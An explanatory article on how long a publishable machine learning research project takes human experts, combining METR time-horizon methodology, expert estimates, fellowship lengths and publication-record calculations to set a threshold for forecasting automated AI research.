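# How long a machine learning research project takes a human expert, and what that length says about automating AI research

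## Why measure AI research ability in months of human work?

AI research automation means using AI systems to do some or all of the work that people do to develop AI. The leading AI companies already use AI for much of their programming, and forecasters try to predict when it could do the rest. They often express their forecasts in terms of how long the work would take a person. The nonprofit METR wrote in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that, if recent trends hold, AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) may match human researchers at months-long projects in under a decade.

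Any such forecast must first specify the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems must be able to handle before they can do AI research unaided. One of the test tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is to make a trading simulation run thirty times faster on a graphics chip, which takes a person about eight hours. That is valuable engineering but not a research paper. The right length might be a month, several months or more than a year, and the choice depends on how long research takes the people who do it now.

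When AI can do this work alone matters for risk because AI research produces better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds still better systems. This could compress years of progress into months, leaving governments and companies less time to deal with new dangers. Human researchers who took a smaller part in the work would also lose the opportunities and expertise to find faults in it. Diminishing returns, scarce computing power or tasks that resist automation could slow the loop, but Chan and colleagues call the evidence on these limits preliminary and sometimes mixed. Some acceleration may have begun. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), by the commentator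 thezvi, summarises a partly redacted METR investigation of the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities now advance at roughly twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the gain.

### From a question to a paper

An end-to-end research project runs from choosing a question through experiments and analysis to a finished paper. Suppose a researcher chooses to study whether deleting repeated passages from the training text makes a small language model more accurate. She reads what others have tried, which may change the question or lead her to drop it. She then designs the experiment, choosing the models, the text, the comparisons, and the number of repetitions needed to tell a real effect from luck. She writes the code, launches the training runs and watches them for failures. In the analysis she may find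 that the cleaned text helps on one test and hurts on another, and go back to the design. Finally, she writes the paper and submits it for review. A referee may ask for another comparison, and she then has to return to the code.

This looping is part of what makes a research project one long task rather than many short ones. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task is a coherent unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could finish them in an hour. A research project is harder to divide. Two people can split the reading or the coding, but they can't choose the follow-up experiment until they have the first results.

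Some stages of a project also take longer to evaluate than others. Code often fails within minutes, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. AI performance varies even among the technical stages. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 35% of tasks in launching them. An AI system could plausibly handle the middle of a project well before it could handle the beginning.

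The project ends in a publishable paper, and what counts as publishable depends on the venue. Machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML have a main track and a set of workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme. Main-track reviewers must judge a full paper original, sound and significant enough for the proceedings. Workshops commonly take shorter and more preliminary work, so an interesting result on one dataset may be enough. Chan and colleagues note that workshop standards can be somewhat laxer when they qualify their own example, an automated pipeline that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. The same paper might have needed months more work or a better question to get into the main track, so its acceptance is weak evidence that the pipeline could publish there.

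### How to compute a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa and colleagues proposed it partly because new models soon reach the top score on ordinary benchmarks, and a test hard enough for them is too hard to measure older ones. Human time puts them all on one scale. On their tasks, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) adds that task length is a useful measure because agents often seem to struggle with stringing together long sequences of actions more than they lack the skill for any single step.

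METR pays skilled professionals, called baseliners, to do the tasks and records how long they take. Baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary mean. For a minority of tasks, METR has no reliable human time and uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks instead.

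AI systems then attempt the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran each system about eight times per task and scored every run as a success or a failure against a fixed threshold. Finally they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In a form equivalent to theirs, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

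where t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers chosen to fit the results. The curve depends on the logarithm of human time, so the step from one hour to two counts for as much as the step from ten to twenty. When t equals h the formula gives exactly one half, which makes h the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In an invented example, a system attempts ten tasks at each of six lengths. It completes nine of the half-hour tasks, eight of the one-hour, seven of the two-hour, five of the four-hour, three of the eight-hour and two of the sixteen-hour tasks. The best-fitting curve has a β close to 1. It crosses 50% at about four hours, which is the system's 50% horizon, and 80% at a little over one hour, which is its 80% horizon. Extrapolating the curve to a 167-hour task gives the system about a 2% chance of success. The gap between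 the two horizons is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A time horizon is measured in human working time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't show how long an agent can work alone. A system can also complete tasks longer than its horizon, as o3 did with several tasks of more than four hours. The success rate in a 50% horizon describes tasks of that length as a group, and the odds on any one task can be very different. When METR looked at tasks near the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

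A more serious difficulty in comparing a time horizon with a research project is that the baseliners, whose hours set METR's scale, start each task without prior context. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. On a small set of real software problems from METR's own work, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A researcher in the third month of her own project is much more like the maintainer, so her month could correspond to considerably more than a month on METR's scale. However, about five software fixes are weak evidence for the size of the gap in research.

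The human times also contain errors, which affect the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time (how long the best horizon takes to double) changed by less than 10% in every variant. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested the assumption that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. The assumption holds fairly well over most of the range but fails between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are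 tenfold increases.

Research projects fall at the long end of the scale, where the measurements are weakest. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then, and a month of work is more than ten times that long. METR's November 2026 update includes much longer tasks, but Newsroom America describes their human durations as estimates. Paying enough professionals to spend a month each on the same task would be very expensive, so we have to estimate the length of a research project largely from other evidence, such as what researchers report and what they publish.

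### Hours, months and the cost of a paper

A working day here is 8 hours. A researcher-month is one person's full-time work for a month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours, and a researcher-year is twelve times that, about 2,000 hours. These units count hours worked, so someone who works half-time on a project for six months spends three researcher-months on it. Calendar time also includes waiting for reviewers or for a computer to finish. Training runs for the largest models can last three months or more, as Chan and colleagues point out, but they take up far less than three months of anyone's working time.

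Even when counted in hours worked, the time a paper takes can be measured in two ways. Direct time is the combined hours that everyone involved spent on the project that became the paper. Total time per paper adds a share of the time spent on abandoned projects, resubmissions and other work that produced no paper. Suppose a researcher starts three projects. She drops one after a month because someone else has published the result, and another after six weeks because the effect disappears when she repeats the experiment. The third takes three months and becomes a paper, which one conference rejects and another accepts after two more weeks of revision. Her direct time is three researcher-months, or about 500 hours, and her total time is six researcher-months, or about 1,000 hours.

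Direct time is the closer match to a time horizon, because METR's task lengths also leave out the human attempts that failed. Kwa and colleagues report that fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded on many of the longer tasks, and ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. Full cost instead measures how much labour a laboratory or a whole field uses for each paper it publishes. A system that took over from the researcher in the example would have to carry out the three-month project and also recognise that the other two were not worth finishing.

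## How long do researchers say a publishable project takes?

Researchers' estimates for a publishable project mostly fall between two and six researcher-months. Most are guesses or recollections rather than records kept at the time, and some describe how long a researcher had before a deadline, which may be much less than the work needed.

The estimates discussed here come from a panel of 15 experts, a few individual researchers and one fellowship programme. A good survey would be broader. It would take a random sample of papers from the main track of a conference such as NeurIPS and ask every co-author for their hours, including hours spent on versions that other conferences had rejected. PulseAugur's *ML researchers discuss realistic timelines for top-tier conference papers* summarises a Reddit thread on this question for people who publish at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (another leading conference),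 but the replies are anecdotes from whoever chose to answer, so they can't replace a survey. Luo (2025), in *ICLR Points*, infers the average effort behind a conference paper from publication records rather than asking researchers.

### A panel's guesses about biomarker studies

The most detailed estimates come from Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data*. They built CoDaS, a group of cooperating AI agents that searches fitness tracker and smartphone data for possible biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease or disease risk) and writes up its analysis as a draft paper. In a dataset of about 7,500 adults, it found that people whose sleep length varied more from night to night tended to report more severe depression.

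To judge the drafts, Kim and colleagues recruited 15 experts from fields such as medicine, bioinformatics and machine learning, with between 0 and 19 years of research experience. The experts read drafts by four AI systems without knowing which system had written each one, and scored them much as a journal referee would. They also estimated how many person-days each phase of the work would take if people did it by hand. There were 34 responses, which matches the number of reviewing sessions, so some experts must have answered more than once.

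The mean estimate was 37 person-days (296 hours at eight hours a day, or 1.8 researcher-months), with a standard deviation of 23 and a median of 40. Estimates ranged from 5 days to 90, or more than four researcher-months. The experts allotted the most time to writing the paper (7.8 days on average), followed by machine learning modelling (7.6), cleaning and formatting the data (7.1) and reviewing the literature (6.6). Interpreting the results averaged 4.1 days, and feature engineering, which turns raw readings into useful variables, averaged 4.0. About half of the total was for data and models, and the rest was for reading, interpretation and writing.

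Some of the spread reflects real differences between the studies. Kim and colleagues pooled the responses for three datasets. One had 71 variables and almost no missing values, while another had 5,508 variables and more than half of its values missing, and would plausibly take much longer to clean. The experts may also have had different amounts of work in mind. In 13 of the sessions they scored drafts from another system, Google's AI co-scientist, and one reviewer described these drafts as "just suggestions of ideas". The experts agreed closely about which drafts were better but used the scoring scale differently, and their guesses in days may have varied for the same reason.

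The average could also be too low, because experts estimating from a finished draft don't see most of the dead ends. In the dataset of 7,500 adults, CoDaS generated 145 candidate measures and kept only 34, and a person doing the same study would also spend time on measures that failed. On the other hand, Kim and colleagues asked for the estimates to show the practical effect of automation, and the phrase "conducted manually" may have led some experts to imagine more handwork than a researcher with modern software would do. CoDaS took 6 to 8.5 hours per dataset, but Kim and colleagues warn against treating the comparison with 37 days as a productivity ratio.

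Nobody timed a person doing one of these studies, so the 37-day figure is not based on recorded working time. Kim and colleagues did time a different task, in which 12 clinicians rated the biomarkers. A web page logged when the clinicians opened and submitted each item, and the total was about 25 hours.

The estimates also leave out the work of setting research goals and collecting data. People gave CoDaS its goals, and it used existing datasets. For one of the three datasets, researchers had recruited more than a thousand participants, tracked them for at least two weeks and arranged fasting blood tests. Leaving out data collection matters less for machine learning researchers, who can often download their data, but they still have to find a question worth asking.

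It is also unclear what standard the work would meet after 37 days, because the experts used general categories of referee decision without a particular journal or conference in mind. Of the 21 reviews of CoDaS drafts, 2 recommended acceptance, 8 minor revision, 8 major revision and 3 rejection. In 85% of responses, the experts said they would want the findings confirmed on an independent group of people before considering them publishable. This could take a few days if a suitable dataset existed and many months if somebody had to collect one. The 37 days are therefore closer to the time needed for a complete first draft than for a published paper.

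### Six months for one doctoral project

*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026) estimates that a single study of the kind it describes would typically take a doctoral student six months of full-time work, more than three times the previous figure. An states that this estimate is retrospective and not based on measurement. For the study, An, a Drexel University academic, used language models to write mathematics questions in the style of the SAT, the American college admissions test, and compared them with about a thousand official ones. The project took about 80 hours over ten days, with AI agents doing most of the extraction, coding and scoring.

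An's breakdown has two weeks for finding literature and data, four for extracting and cleaning the official questions, and four for preparing the textbooks that the new questions draw on. Generating and reviewing the questions takes another eight weeks. Designing the evaluation and scoring the questions takes four weeks, and the statistics and write-up take another four. The total is 26 weeks, or a little over six researcher-months.

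The four weeks allowed for scoring are too short for a student to do by hand what the AI agents did. Each of two language models scored more than 3,000 questions on 24 criteria, which makes about 75,000 ratings per model. A student who spent all four weeks on one such set of ratings would have less than eight seconds for each, and no time to design the criteria. The six-month estimate must therefore be for a smaller study or one in which a program does the scoring. A researcher without AI agents would probably have chosen fewer questions, since a few hundred could have served for a first comparison. The same problem affects any estimate of how long a human would take to do a project designed around cheap AI labour.

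An's estimate is longer than the CoDaS panel's partly because it includes preparing the data. Eight of An's 26 weeks go to extracting questions and preparing textbooks, whereas the panel judged studies whose datasets already existed. The remaining 18 weeks still come to 90 working days, which equals the highest of the panel's 34 guesses. An also assumes a student who already knows the field, much like the software maintainers whom Kwa and colleagues compared with outside contractors, so a newcomer would need longer.

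Neither breakdown has an entry for choosing the question, although An spent about 8 of the 80 hours framing the research and defining the problem, even with AI help. Building and running the software took 42 hours, data collection 10, evaluation and statistics 12, and checking and interpreting the results another 8. These are An's approximate figures for a single project, so they are weak evidence of how researchers in general divide their time. They suggest that framing the question takes a noticeable share of a project once AI does most of the routine work. This stage is hard to time in an ordinary project because ideas often come from reading or from a previous project.

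Estimates of writing time depend on what they include. The CoDaS panel allowed 7.8 days. Supervisors sometimes advise researchers to switch from experiments to writing a month before a conference deadline, which is about 21 working days. In that month the researcher also gets feedback, redraws figures and looks for weaknesses in the evidence, and may have to run another experiment as a result.

### Projects planned to fit a deadline

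Conference deadlines give researchers a reason to plan projects of a particular length. In *Right Questions*, Irpan (2016) described having just over a month to get from an idea to a paper for ICLR, with the next big deadline, for ICML, about three months later. Based on his past projects, he thought he was unlikely even to have results within a month. He also worked long hours, so his month probably contained more than the standard 167 working hours. He published the account days after the deadline, so it is fresher than most recollections. However, a month was the time he had, and he plainly considered it too short.

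Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who supervises doctoral students, writes that students sometimes come to him two months before a deadline and ask for something they could achieve in that time. He is complaining about a conference system that he thinks encourages incremental work and pressures students to submit as many papers as possible. Some students evidently consider two months enough if the supervisor supplies the idea. Bengio doesn't say how many of them succeed, and he would presumably prefer many of them to take on longer projects.

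Because deadlines are a few months apart, researchers partly choose how long a project takes. A researcher who expects to need four months can narrow the question to make the next deadline, or keep it broad and wait for the following one. The same topic might produce a two-month paper on one dataset or a six-month paper on several. An estimate based on papers that met a deadline will tend to reflect the narrower version, and will leave out projects where researchers gave up on the deadline or the project.

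Researchers may also try several ideas before committing to one. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, newcomers can run sprints of one to two weeks and continue only with the most promising. Someone recalling how long the paper took may leave out the abandoned sprints, but these belong in the total time per paper because they helped the researcher find a project that would work.

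### What a twelve-week fellowship includes

Fellowships of fixed length provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. MATS, a fellowship that pairs researchers with mentors in AI safety, ran for 12 weeks in summer 2026, and its autumn programme lasts ten weeks. Twelve full-time weeks come to 480 hours, or 2.9 researcher-months. MATS fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers, so a project that starts in a programme of this length can lead to a paper. But we can't tell from that total how many fellows finish a paper within the 12 weeks, or how many of the papers were accepted to the main track of a conference rather than a workshop.

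MATS reports that about 75% of fellows go on from the 12-week first phase to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and that extensions account for about 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme. These figures are consistent with every extension lasting the minimum six months. If three quarters of fellows add 26 weeks to their first 12, the average fellow spends nearly 32 weeks in the programme, 62% of them in the extension.

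According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for the extension in recent cohorts got a place. If this figure and the 75% describe similar cohorts, more than nine in ten fellows apply. They may apply to finish a paper, begin a second project or keep their funding, so the extension doesn't show how long one paper takes. It does suggest that few fellows consider their research complete after 12 weeks.

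Fellows also get a lot of help. In summer 2026, each had a mentor, a dedicated research manager and a $12,000 computing budget, and MATS provided housing and meals. Fellows develop their research directions with their mentors and become more independent during the programme, but MATS expects high autonomy only by the extension phase. An experienced mentor can save a newcomer weeks by pointing out that someone has already answered a question or that an experiment would need too much computing power. An AI system that had to choose its own question and plan its own experiments would be doing more than most fellows do alone in their first 12 weeks.

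The length of the programme also leaves out other people's work. If a mentor spends two hours a week on a fellow's project and a second fellow works on it half-time, the direct time is 744 hours, or about 4.5 researcher-months, although the programme lasts only 12 weeks. The 12 weeks also may not be what MATS considers the natural length of a project, since a programme from June to August also suits students on their summer break.

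### Co-authors and resubmissions

Estimates for a single researcher are especially misleading when a project has a large team. Kim and colleagues' own paper has 36 authors. They built and tested an AI system, so their project resembles machine learning research more than the biomarker studies do. If each author had contributed just one working week, the direct time would come to 1,440 hours, or 8.6 researcher-months, nearly five times their panel's estimate for a biomarker study.

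The estimates also leave out most of what happens after submission. In *If At First You Don't Succeed…*, Rieck counted the rejections each of his papers received before acceptance. He was surprised to find that most were accepted at the first attempt, and that papers rejected twice were typically accepted at the third. A few took much longer. One paper, on generating molecules, was rejected four times, from NeurIPS 2023 to NeurIPS 2024, before ICLR 2025 accepted it. Rejections don't translate directly into hours of work, since one resubmission may need only a new introduction and another several weeks of experiments. Bengio says reviewers' decisions are noisy enough that authors can resubmit rejected work to the next conference and eventually get it accepted. Some of the delay may therefore involve little further research.

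Two to three researcher-months seems a reasonable estimate for a modest project when the researcher starts with data, a well-chosen question and close supervision. A project without these advantages could easily take six researcher-months, but the only direct estimate of that size is An's guess about one study. None of the figures is reliable enough to show how the time needed for a typical workshop paper differs from that for a typical main-track paper. The table converts the figures to researcher-months, assuming one person working 40 hours a week.

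| Source | Kind of project | Basis | Researcher-months | Stages left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Biomarker study on existing data | Experts' guesses after reading AI-written drafts | Mean 1.8, median 1.9, range 0.2 to 4.3 | Choosing the question, collecting data, confirming results on new participants, peer review |
| An | Study of AI-written test questions | Author's retrospective guess | About 6 | Learning the field, choosing the question, peer review |
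| Irpan | Paper for ICLR | Time available, described days after the deadline | Just over 1, which he thought too short | Peer review and resubmission |
| Bengio | Student paper for the next deadline | Supervisor's anecdote about what students ask for | About 2 | Finding the idea, peer review and resubmission |
| MATS, first phase | Mentored AI safety research | Fixed programme length, summer 2026 | 2.9 | Mentors' and co-authors' time, any work finished later, peer review |
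| MATS, with extension | Increasingly independent AI safety research, possibly several papers | Fixed programme length | About 9 to 15 | Mentors' and co-authors' time |

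## What do publication records imply about the cost of a paper?

Publication records imply that a paper at a leading machine learning conference takes between 13 and 23 person-months, far more than the two to six months that researchers usually estimate. The higher figures come from dividing the research effort in a field by the number of papers the field produced. This top-down method doesn't rely on anyone's memory, and it includes the time spent on failed projects. But it also includes courses, teaching and other work that has little to do with papers.

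### Professors' time per paper

Luo devised the ICLR point to compare publication records across computer science, where a paper in one area can take several times as much work as a paper in another. One point is the average effort behind one paper at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. Research effort is hard to measure, so Luo uses the number of professors in an area as a stand-in and divides it by the number of papers at the area's top conferences.

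The paper counts come from DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, and cover 2019 to 2023. The professor counts come from CSRankings, which ranks university departments and lists 30,402 full-time, tenure-track staff at 646 universities who can supervise doctoral students in computer science. Luo divides each professor who publishes in several areas equally among those areas, so someone who works on both machine learning and computer vision adds a half to each.

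The method assumes that the average professor puts the same effort into research each year, whatever the area, and that most academic research effort goes towards papers at top conferences. These assumptions are reasonable for comparing areas, because an error that affects every area equally cancels out. But the error remains when we convert points into months. If professors spend a third of their effort on journal articles and workshop papers, the method counts that third as effort spent on their conference papers.

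For machine learning, Luo counts 1,716.55 professors and 22,851 papers. Multiplying the professors by five years gives the cost of a paper:

1,716.55 × 5 / 22,851 ≈ 0.38 faculty-years, or 4.5 faculty-months

By this measure, robotics and computer vision are the only areas of computer science where a paper takes less faculty time than in machine learning. An operating systems paper counts as 4.31 points, or about 19 faculty-months. Luo warns that the differences partly reflect how many students and grants each area has and how complete a paper its conferences expect.

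A faculty-month here is a month of a professor's employment. A professor who spends half her time on teaching and administration would spend a little over two months of research time on each paper, much of it on supervision.

### Authors missing from the count

The 4.5-month figure may be too low because some of the papers have no professor among their authors. Luo does not describe removing papers written entirely outside universities, and DBLP indexes all the papers at these conferences. According to yearly totals in the forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming!*, ICML alone accepted 6,107 papers in the five years. That is more than a quarter of Luo's total, which is consistent with the total including every paper.

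Company researchers write a substantial share of these papers. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* lists Google as the most frequent affiliation, with 580 entries against 363 for Tsinghua University. Many Google researchers write papers with academics, so these counts don't measure how many papers had no university author. If a quarter had none, the estimate for the remaining papers would rise from 4.5 to 6.0 faculty-months each.

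The count of professors also seems to leave out those who published nothing at these conferences. Luo's figures for all 27 areas add up to about 12,700 professors, fewer than half of those in the dataset. Some of the others presumably worked on papers that no top conference accepted, so leaving them out understates the average effort behind each accepted paper.

### Adding students and postdocs

The largest omission is the students and postdocs who do much of the work. The Computing Research Association (CRA) surveys computing departments in the United States and Canada. In 2025 they reported 4,791 tenure-track professors and 532 postdocs (*Faculty Demographics*), and 19,052 doctoral students (*Doctoral Programs*). That is about four doctoral students per professor and one postdoc for every nine professors, so the average research group has about five people.

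This average covers all of computing, and more than two thirds of the universities in Luo's dataset are outside the United States. Machine learning groups may well be larger, since CRA reports that AI-related specialties take the largest share of new doctorates. Master's students and undergraduates also contribute to papers. The table therefore shows several group sizes. Its last column assumes, for illustration, that everyone spends half their working time on research.

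| People in the group, including the professor | Person-months per paper, all working time | Person-months per paper, research time only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| 5 (about the CRA average) | 22.5 | 11.3 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 18.0 |

Dividing the 22.5 person-months among a paper's authors makes the total easier to reconcile with researchers' recollections. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) reports that ICLR 2022 papers chosen for oral presentation had 5.33 authors on average, while papers withdrawn by their authors or rejected by the organisers without review had 4.26. Five authors sharing the total equally would have 4.5 months each, including time spent on teaching and courses. A lead author who remembers spending four months on a paper could therefore be right about her own time while leaving out most of the total.

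Faculty time per paper has probably fallen since 2023. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied Luo's method to AI as a whole. They found that output per professor had doubled within a decade to more than 4.5 papers a year, or less than 2.7 faculty-months per paper. (They call this a per-author rate in their abstract, but their formula divides by professors.) Luo's five AI areas together come to 5.4 faculty-months per paper for 2019 to 2023. Part of the difference may come from how professors are counted, because Chen and colleagues track their number year by year while Luo uses one total for the whole period.

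More papers per professor could mean larger groups, more help from AI or less work in each paper. The programme chairs of ICML 2026 are worried about the last of these. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) describes "thinly sliced contributions", where authors submit many papers with small variations on the same theme, and says generative AI has made the problem worse. ICML received 12,107 submissions in 2025 and 24,661 in 2026. Luo's figures are therefore a poor guide to how much work a paper takes now. They may still be the better baseline for automation, because the aim is to measure human work and researchers had much less help from AI for most of 2019 to 2023.

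### A second estimate from job candidates

We can also start from individual careers. Luo collected the publication records of 57 doctoral students and postdocs who gave job talks at a top-30 computer science department in 2024 and 2025. The AI candidates averaged 5.32 points for papers on which they were first author. When Luo divided the points for each of their papers equally among its authors, they averaged 3.35. Assuming that each candidate had done six years of research, or 72 months, the cost is:

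72 / 5.32 ≈ 13.5 months per first-author point

72 / 3.35 ≈ 21.5 months per author-adjusted point

The first-author figure leaves out co-authors' work on the candidate's papers and counts the time she spent on other people's papers as time spent on her own. The author-adjusted figure is closer to the total labour behind a paper, because it credits her with only her share of each one. However, equal shares probably give these candidates too little credit. They were first authors for about a third of their 16.2 total points, although their papers had nearly five authors on average. If first authors do more than an equal share of the work, the true labour per paper is below 21.5 months.

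The author-adjusted figure is very close to the 22.5 person-months for a group of five. This is mildly reassuring, since one calculation uses data on professors and the other uses data on people looking for their first faculty job. But both depend on a rough assumption, and assuming a group of four or a career of eight years would make the figures differ more.

Six years of research may be too low an estimate. CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports the previous position of 218 new assistant professors, of whom 38% came from a recent postdoc and only 17% came straight from a doctorate. Assuming eight years of research instead would raise the two figures to 18.0 and 28.7 months.

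A paper's points also depend on where it was published. A computer vision paper earns 0.83 points and a paper at AAAI or IJCAI, two general AI conferences, earns 1.89, so 5.32 points could mean about six papers or about three. Some papers earn none, such as the several that one candidate had at COLT, a learning theory conference that CSRankings doesn't include.

These candidates are also unusually productive, or they wouldn't have got interviews at a leading department. An average doctoral graduate presumably publishes fewer papers in the same period, so the same calculation would give a longer time per paper.

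### Why the totals exceed direct estimates

Much of the gap between these totals and researchers' own estimates comes from time that researchers wouldn't count as part of a project. Doctoral students take courses, teach undergraduates and learn the field before they produce anything publishable. They also help with other people's papers and start projects they later drop.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose the average AI candidate spends a third of her six years on courses and teaching, which leaves 48 months. She also has about 11 points from papers on which she wasn't first author, and allowing two weeks for each leaves about 43 months. If a quarter of that time goes to projects that never became papers, she has 32 months for her 5.32 first-author points, or six months per point. The shares are invented, but none seems extreme, and together they reduce the estimate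 from 13.5 months per point to the top of the range that researchers report.

By the same reasoning, the full labor per paper should include time spent on abandoned projects and resubmissions but not on courses or teaching. Halving the raw total of 22.5 person-months for a group of five gives about 11, and taking a third off the 21.5 months for job candidates gives about 14. A reasonable guess for a main-track paper in Luo's period is therefore 10 to 15 person-months. Papers with no university author would raise this estimate, and unequal shares among authors would lower it.

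### What rejection adds

Machine learning conferences reject most main-track submissions. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions, or 26.6%, and its acceptance rate stayed between 21.5% and 27.9% every year from 2015 to 2025. If every submission had the same chance and authors resubmitted until accepted, the average paper would need about 3.8 attempts (1/0.266). In practice, reviewers accept strong papers sooner, and authors eventually abandon some of the weak ones or send them elsewhere.

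Rieck's record of his own submissions gives a lower figure of 1.8 submissions per paper, based on 30 papers and 25 rejections. The record includes only papers that were eventually accepted, so it omits any that he and his co-authors gave up on. His acceptance rate per submission, 55%, is also about twice ICML's, and a few of his papers appeared at other venues after top conferences rejected them. A typical researcher probably needs more than 1.8 submissions per paper.

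The amount of work between submissions varies a great deal. The paper on generating molecules, which conferences rejected four times, changed mainly in its wording and the order of its content, according to Rieck. ICLR then chose it for a spotlight presentation, which he says only the top 5% of submissions receive. After another paper, on measuring the diversity of a model's internal representations, was rejected, its authors changed direction because their experiments made a poor case for the method.

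If a project takes 500 hours before its first submission, Rieck's average of 0.83 rejections would add about 67 hours (13%) at two weeks per revision, or 200 hours (40%) at six. Revision alone is therefore unlikely to explain why publication records give such high totals. Rejected papers that never appear anywhere matter more, because all the hours spent on them are counted towards the papers that do appear.

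Reviewing takes time too. ICLR has obtained about four reviews per submission since 2021, up from three, according to *Execution and Evaluation* (2026). At four per submission and ICML's acceptance rate, reviewers would write about 15 reviews for each accepted paper. If each review takes four hours, which is only a guess, they would spend about 60 hours per accepted paper. The people who write the papers do much of this reviewing, and since 2025 ICLR has required every submission to have an author registered to review.

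Rejection delays a paper's publication far more than it adds to anyone's working hours. Chen and colleagues put the time from submission to presentation at nearly seven months, so a paper that needs two or three attempts can take more than a year to appear. Journals with no fixed deadlines also have delays. In *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, Robertson (2026) examined 4,865 submissions to the machine learning journal TMLR. The median wait from the third review to the decision was 45 days, and a tenth of papers waited more than 72 days. The journal rejected about 28% of papers regardless of how long they had waited.

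Authors can start another project while they wait, so most of this delay takes no labour. But it can create work in a fast-moving field. Chen and colleagues point out that the best published results may have changed by the next deadline and that a rejected paper often no longer looks new enough. The authors then have to run new comparisons or find another contribution, even if the original experiments were sound.

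### Direct time or full cost?

Forecasters can state the length of project that an AI system must handle as either direct time or total time. Total time is at least twice as long on most of these estimates.

Direct time is the closer match to a time horizon, which describes single tasks. A researcher who drops one project after two months and publishes another after three has done two tasks, and a system that could handle three-month projects could do both. Adding them gives five months, which is longer than either task. Courses and teaching don't belong in the threshold either. Each new doctoral student has to learn the field from the beginning, whereas a company can train a model once and run many copies.

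The argument for counting time spent on abandoned projects is that direct time covers only the projects that succeeded, while an automated system would also have to recognise which ones aren't worth finishing. Abandoned work can also be part of the task of producing a paper. When Rieck and his co-authors changed direction, what they had learned from the earlier experiments presumably shaped their published paper, so measuring only from the change of direction would understate how long it took.

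Full cost is also the right figure for estimating how much labour automation would save. A laboratory would have to pay for an AI system's failed runs as well as its successful ones, and there could be many failed runs if the system succeeds half the time. Comparing the cost of all the runs with only the direct time behind one human paper would make the system look worse than it is.

Direct time seems the better choice for a threshold, as long as it includes co-authors' hours and any earlier attempts that led to the same paper. The resulting estimate would often be longer than the lead author remembers, but still much shorter than the 20 months or more calculated directly from publication records. A threshold that long would require an AI system to complete a single task several times longer than most researchers say their projects take.

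## What has been found when experts were timed?

When timed, experts spent about 118 hours, or 0.7 researcher-months, on the two main stages of a small research project. This is much less than the two to six months researchers usually estimate for a publishable project, but the timed projects were small by design, and reviewers on average considered the resulting papers too weak for a leading conference. The other experiments that recorded experts' hours covered narrower tasks, such as speeding up a training script or reproducing somebody else's results.

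### Timing the idea and the experiments

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers to write one research idea each, so that reviewers could compare the ideas with a language model's. Each idea was a proposal of about 900 words, with a method, a step-by-step plan for the experiments and a fallback in case the method failed. The writers worked in natural language processing, the branch of machine learning that deals with text. Most were doctoral students, and they had 12 papers each on average. They had ten days and received $300, with another $1,000 for the five best ideas. They spent 5.5 hours on average, with a range of 2 to 15 hours.

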